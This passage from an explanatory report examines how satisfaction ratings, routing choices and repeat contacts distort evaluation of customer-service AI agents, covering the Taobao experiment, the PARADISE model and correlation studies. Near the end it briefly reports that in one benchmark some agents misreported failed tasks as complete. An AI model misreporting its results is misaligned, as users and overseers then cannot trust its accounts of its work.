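An agent's average can also rise because it handles different cases. Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are easy and earn the agent 4.5 on average, and 300 are hard and earn it 2.5. Its overall average is

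(700 × 4.5 + 300 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 3.90

If the company sends 200 of the hard cases straight to human staff, the agent's average becomes

(700 × 4.5 + 100 × 2.5) / 800 = 4.25

The agent hasn't changed. If the staff score 3.0 on those 200 cases, they now look much worse than the agent, even though the agent would have scored lower on them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between tNPS and the self-service rate. It can't easily explain their card delivery result, because the self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points at the same time, meaning the agent kept more cases. But it may distort their comparison with human staff. The card delivery agent's tNPS was 10 points below the human experts', and because the experts receive the conversations the agent couldn't handle, the gap would probably be larger on identical cases.

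The Taobao experiment made a fairer comparison. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers either to supervise its AI agent on standard chats or to handle those chats themselves. Its system first separated the standard chats, which the agent could attempt, from those that needed a person, so both groups had the same kind of case. The agent made chats shorter but substantially lowered customers' ratings of the standard chats. It had little effect on how often customers came back about the same issue. Wang and colleagues found that human takeovers worked less well when the customer was already frustrated, and that workers put less effort into those chats.

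### PARADISE and the weights behind satisfaction

Even if every customer replied, a high rating wouldn't prove that the agent had solved the problem. Researchers were already studying this question in the 1990s, with telephone systems that answered spoken questions. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) modelled satisfaction as a result of task success and the costs of the conversation:

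performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures agreement between the information exchanged in the conversation and an answer key, rather than between two raters. Each cᵢ measures something the agent should keep low, such as the number of utterances or the number spent correcting misunderstandings. N converts each measure to a z-score so that seconds, utterances and kappas are on the same scale. A regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict users' satisfaction ratings. Researchers can then use these weights to predict satisfaction without further surveys.

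The paper illustrates the method with invented data on two train-timetable agents, each with eight users:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (average κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances spent on corrections | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to corrections, and these two measures explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent B therefore gets the better performance score, 0.44 against −0.44, although it gets the details of the journey wrong more often. The score reflects what pleases users, and a user may be pleased with a quick conversation if they don't notice a wrong departure time until later.

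*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) found that speech recognition quality contributed most to real users' satisfaction with a timetable system called TOOT, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (−0.14). Walker and colleagues warned against applying one system's weights to another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) adds that the method couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

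Some measures of user effort have also changed in meaning. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports that people using a software agent sent 32% fewer messages when it ran on GPT-5 than in the comparison, which would normally suggest that it required less effort. But they were less satisfied than with Claude Sonnet 4, and their conversations were often short because they had given up.

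### Why estimates of the correlation differ

Many studies of software usability have measured the link between satisfaction and success. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data from 73 studies. In the 39 that measured both effectiveness (such as error rates or completed tasks) and satisfaction, the average correlation was 0.164, with a margin of 0.062. The correlation was positive in 86% of the studies, but a correlation of 0.164 explains less than 3% of the variance.

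Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found a much stronger link between task completion and satisfaction in data from 90 usability tests. The correlation was 0.51 when users rated their satisfaction after each task, but 0.24 when they rated it once at the end of the test. Ratings given at the end may reflect more than the tasks, such as the brand, past experience with the product or whatever happened last. Most of the studies that Hornbæk and Law collected asked only once or twice per person, which partly explains their lower figure. Those studies also covered a wider range of tasks and more complex measures of success, such as the quality of an essay.

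Restricted range lowers these correlations, as it did the ICCs in the hip surgery study. Suppose success adds one point to a rating that otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.45 if half the users succeed, but only 0.21 if 95% do.

Users also don't always know whether they succeeded. In six of the studies, users' opinion of their own success had an average correlation of 0.22 with their measured success, which Hornbæk and Law couldn't distinguish from zero. The developers who thought AI had made them faster similarly misjudged how long their work took.

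A weak correlation between success and satisfaction in individual conversations can become strong when ratings are averaged by agent. Suppose the correlation across individual conversations is 0.16, about half of all conversations succeed, and agents' success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the agents differ in nothing else that customers care about, then with 1,000 ratings per agent, the correlation between agents' average ratings and their success rates would be about 0.7. A company could then use satisfaction to rank its agents fairly well, but not to tell which customers had their problems solved. An agent with an unusually pleasant manner would violate the assumption that agents don't differ in other ways, and would rank too high.

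### Satisfied customers with unsolved problems

Recent tests with language-model agents have found a weak link or none between satisfaction ratings and task success in single conversations. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 conversations in which agents helped simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A benchmark had already checked whether each agent completed its task. The readers agreed well on satisfaction (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79), but the correlation between their ratings and task success was −0.147. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfactory (57.5%), almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%).

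With only 40 conversations, the 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so a modest link is still possible. The raters were also outsiders reading transcripts, whereas a real customer would know, at least after a few days, whether their refund had arrived.

Access to information seems to matter a great deal. A model judge that could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did much better on a larger set of conversations. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of the whole set. It also ranked 25 agent set-ups in nearly the same order as the benchmark did (rank correlation 0.94). But when two set-ups had success rates within 10 percentage points of each other, as versions a company is choosing between often do, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

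Two other studies suggest that people judge agents both on whether they complete the task and on how they handle it. In *AURA* (2025), people compared conversations by different agents. When two airline agents had the same completion rate, people tended to prefer the one that scored higher on the other qualities measured. When two retail agents scored the same on those qualities, people tended to prefer the one that completed more tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Some of these users were dissatisfied with completed tasks, and they often thought that failed tasks were complete, sometimes because the agent had misreported the result.

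A high rating for an unsolved problem isn't always a mistake. In Hong and Potteiger's data, one customer reported that part of an order was missing. The assistant couldn't fix this but recorded the details, and the customer gave it a 5. Another customer asked where to buy a product, received polite guidance on something else, and gave a 1. The first customer was probably rating how the company handled the complaint, while the second was probably rating whether the assistant had answered the question.

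A company can learn more by checking later whether the problem has come back. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Repeat contacts, like the support tickets in the interviewing agent case, don't depend on anyone answering a survey. But counting them misses customers who give up and includes some who only want to know when their refund will arrive.
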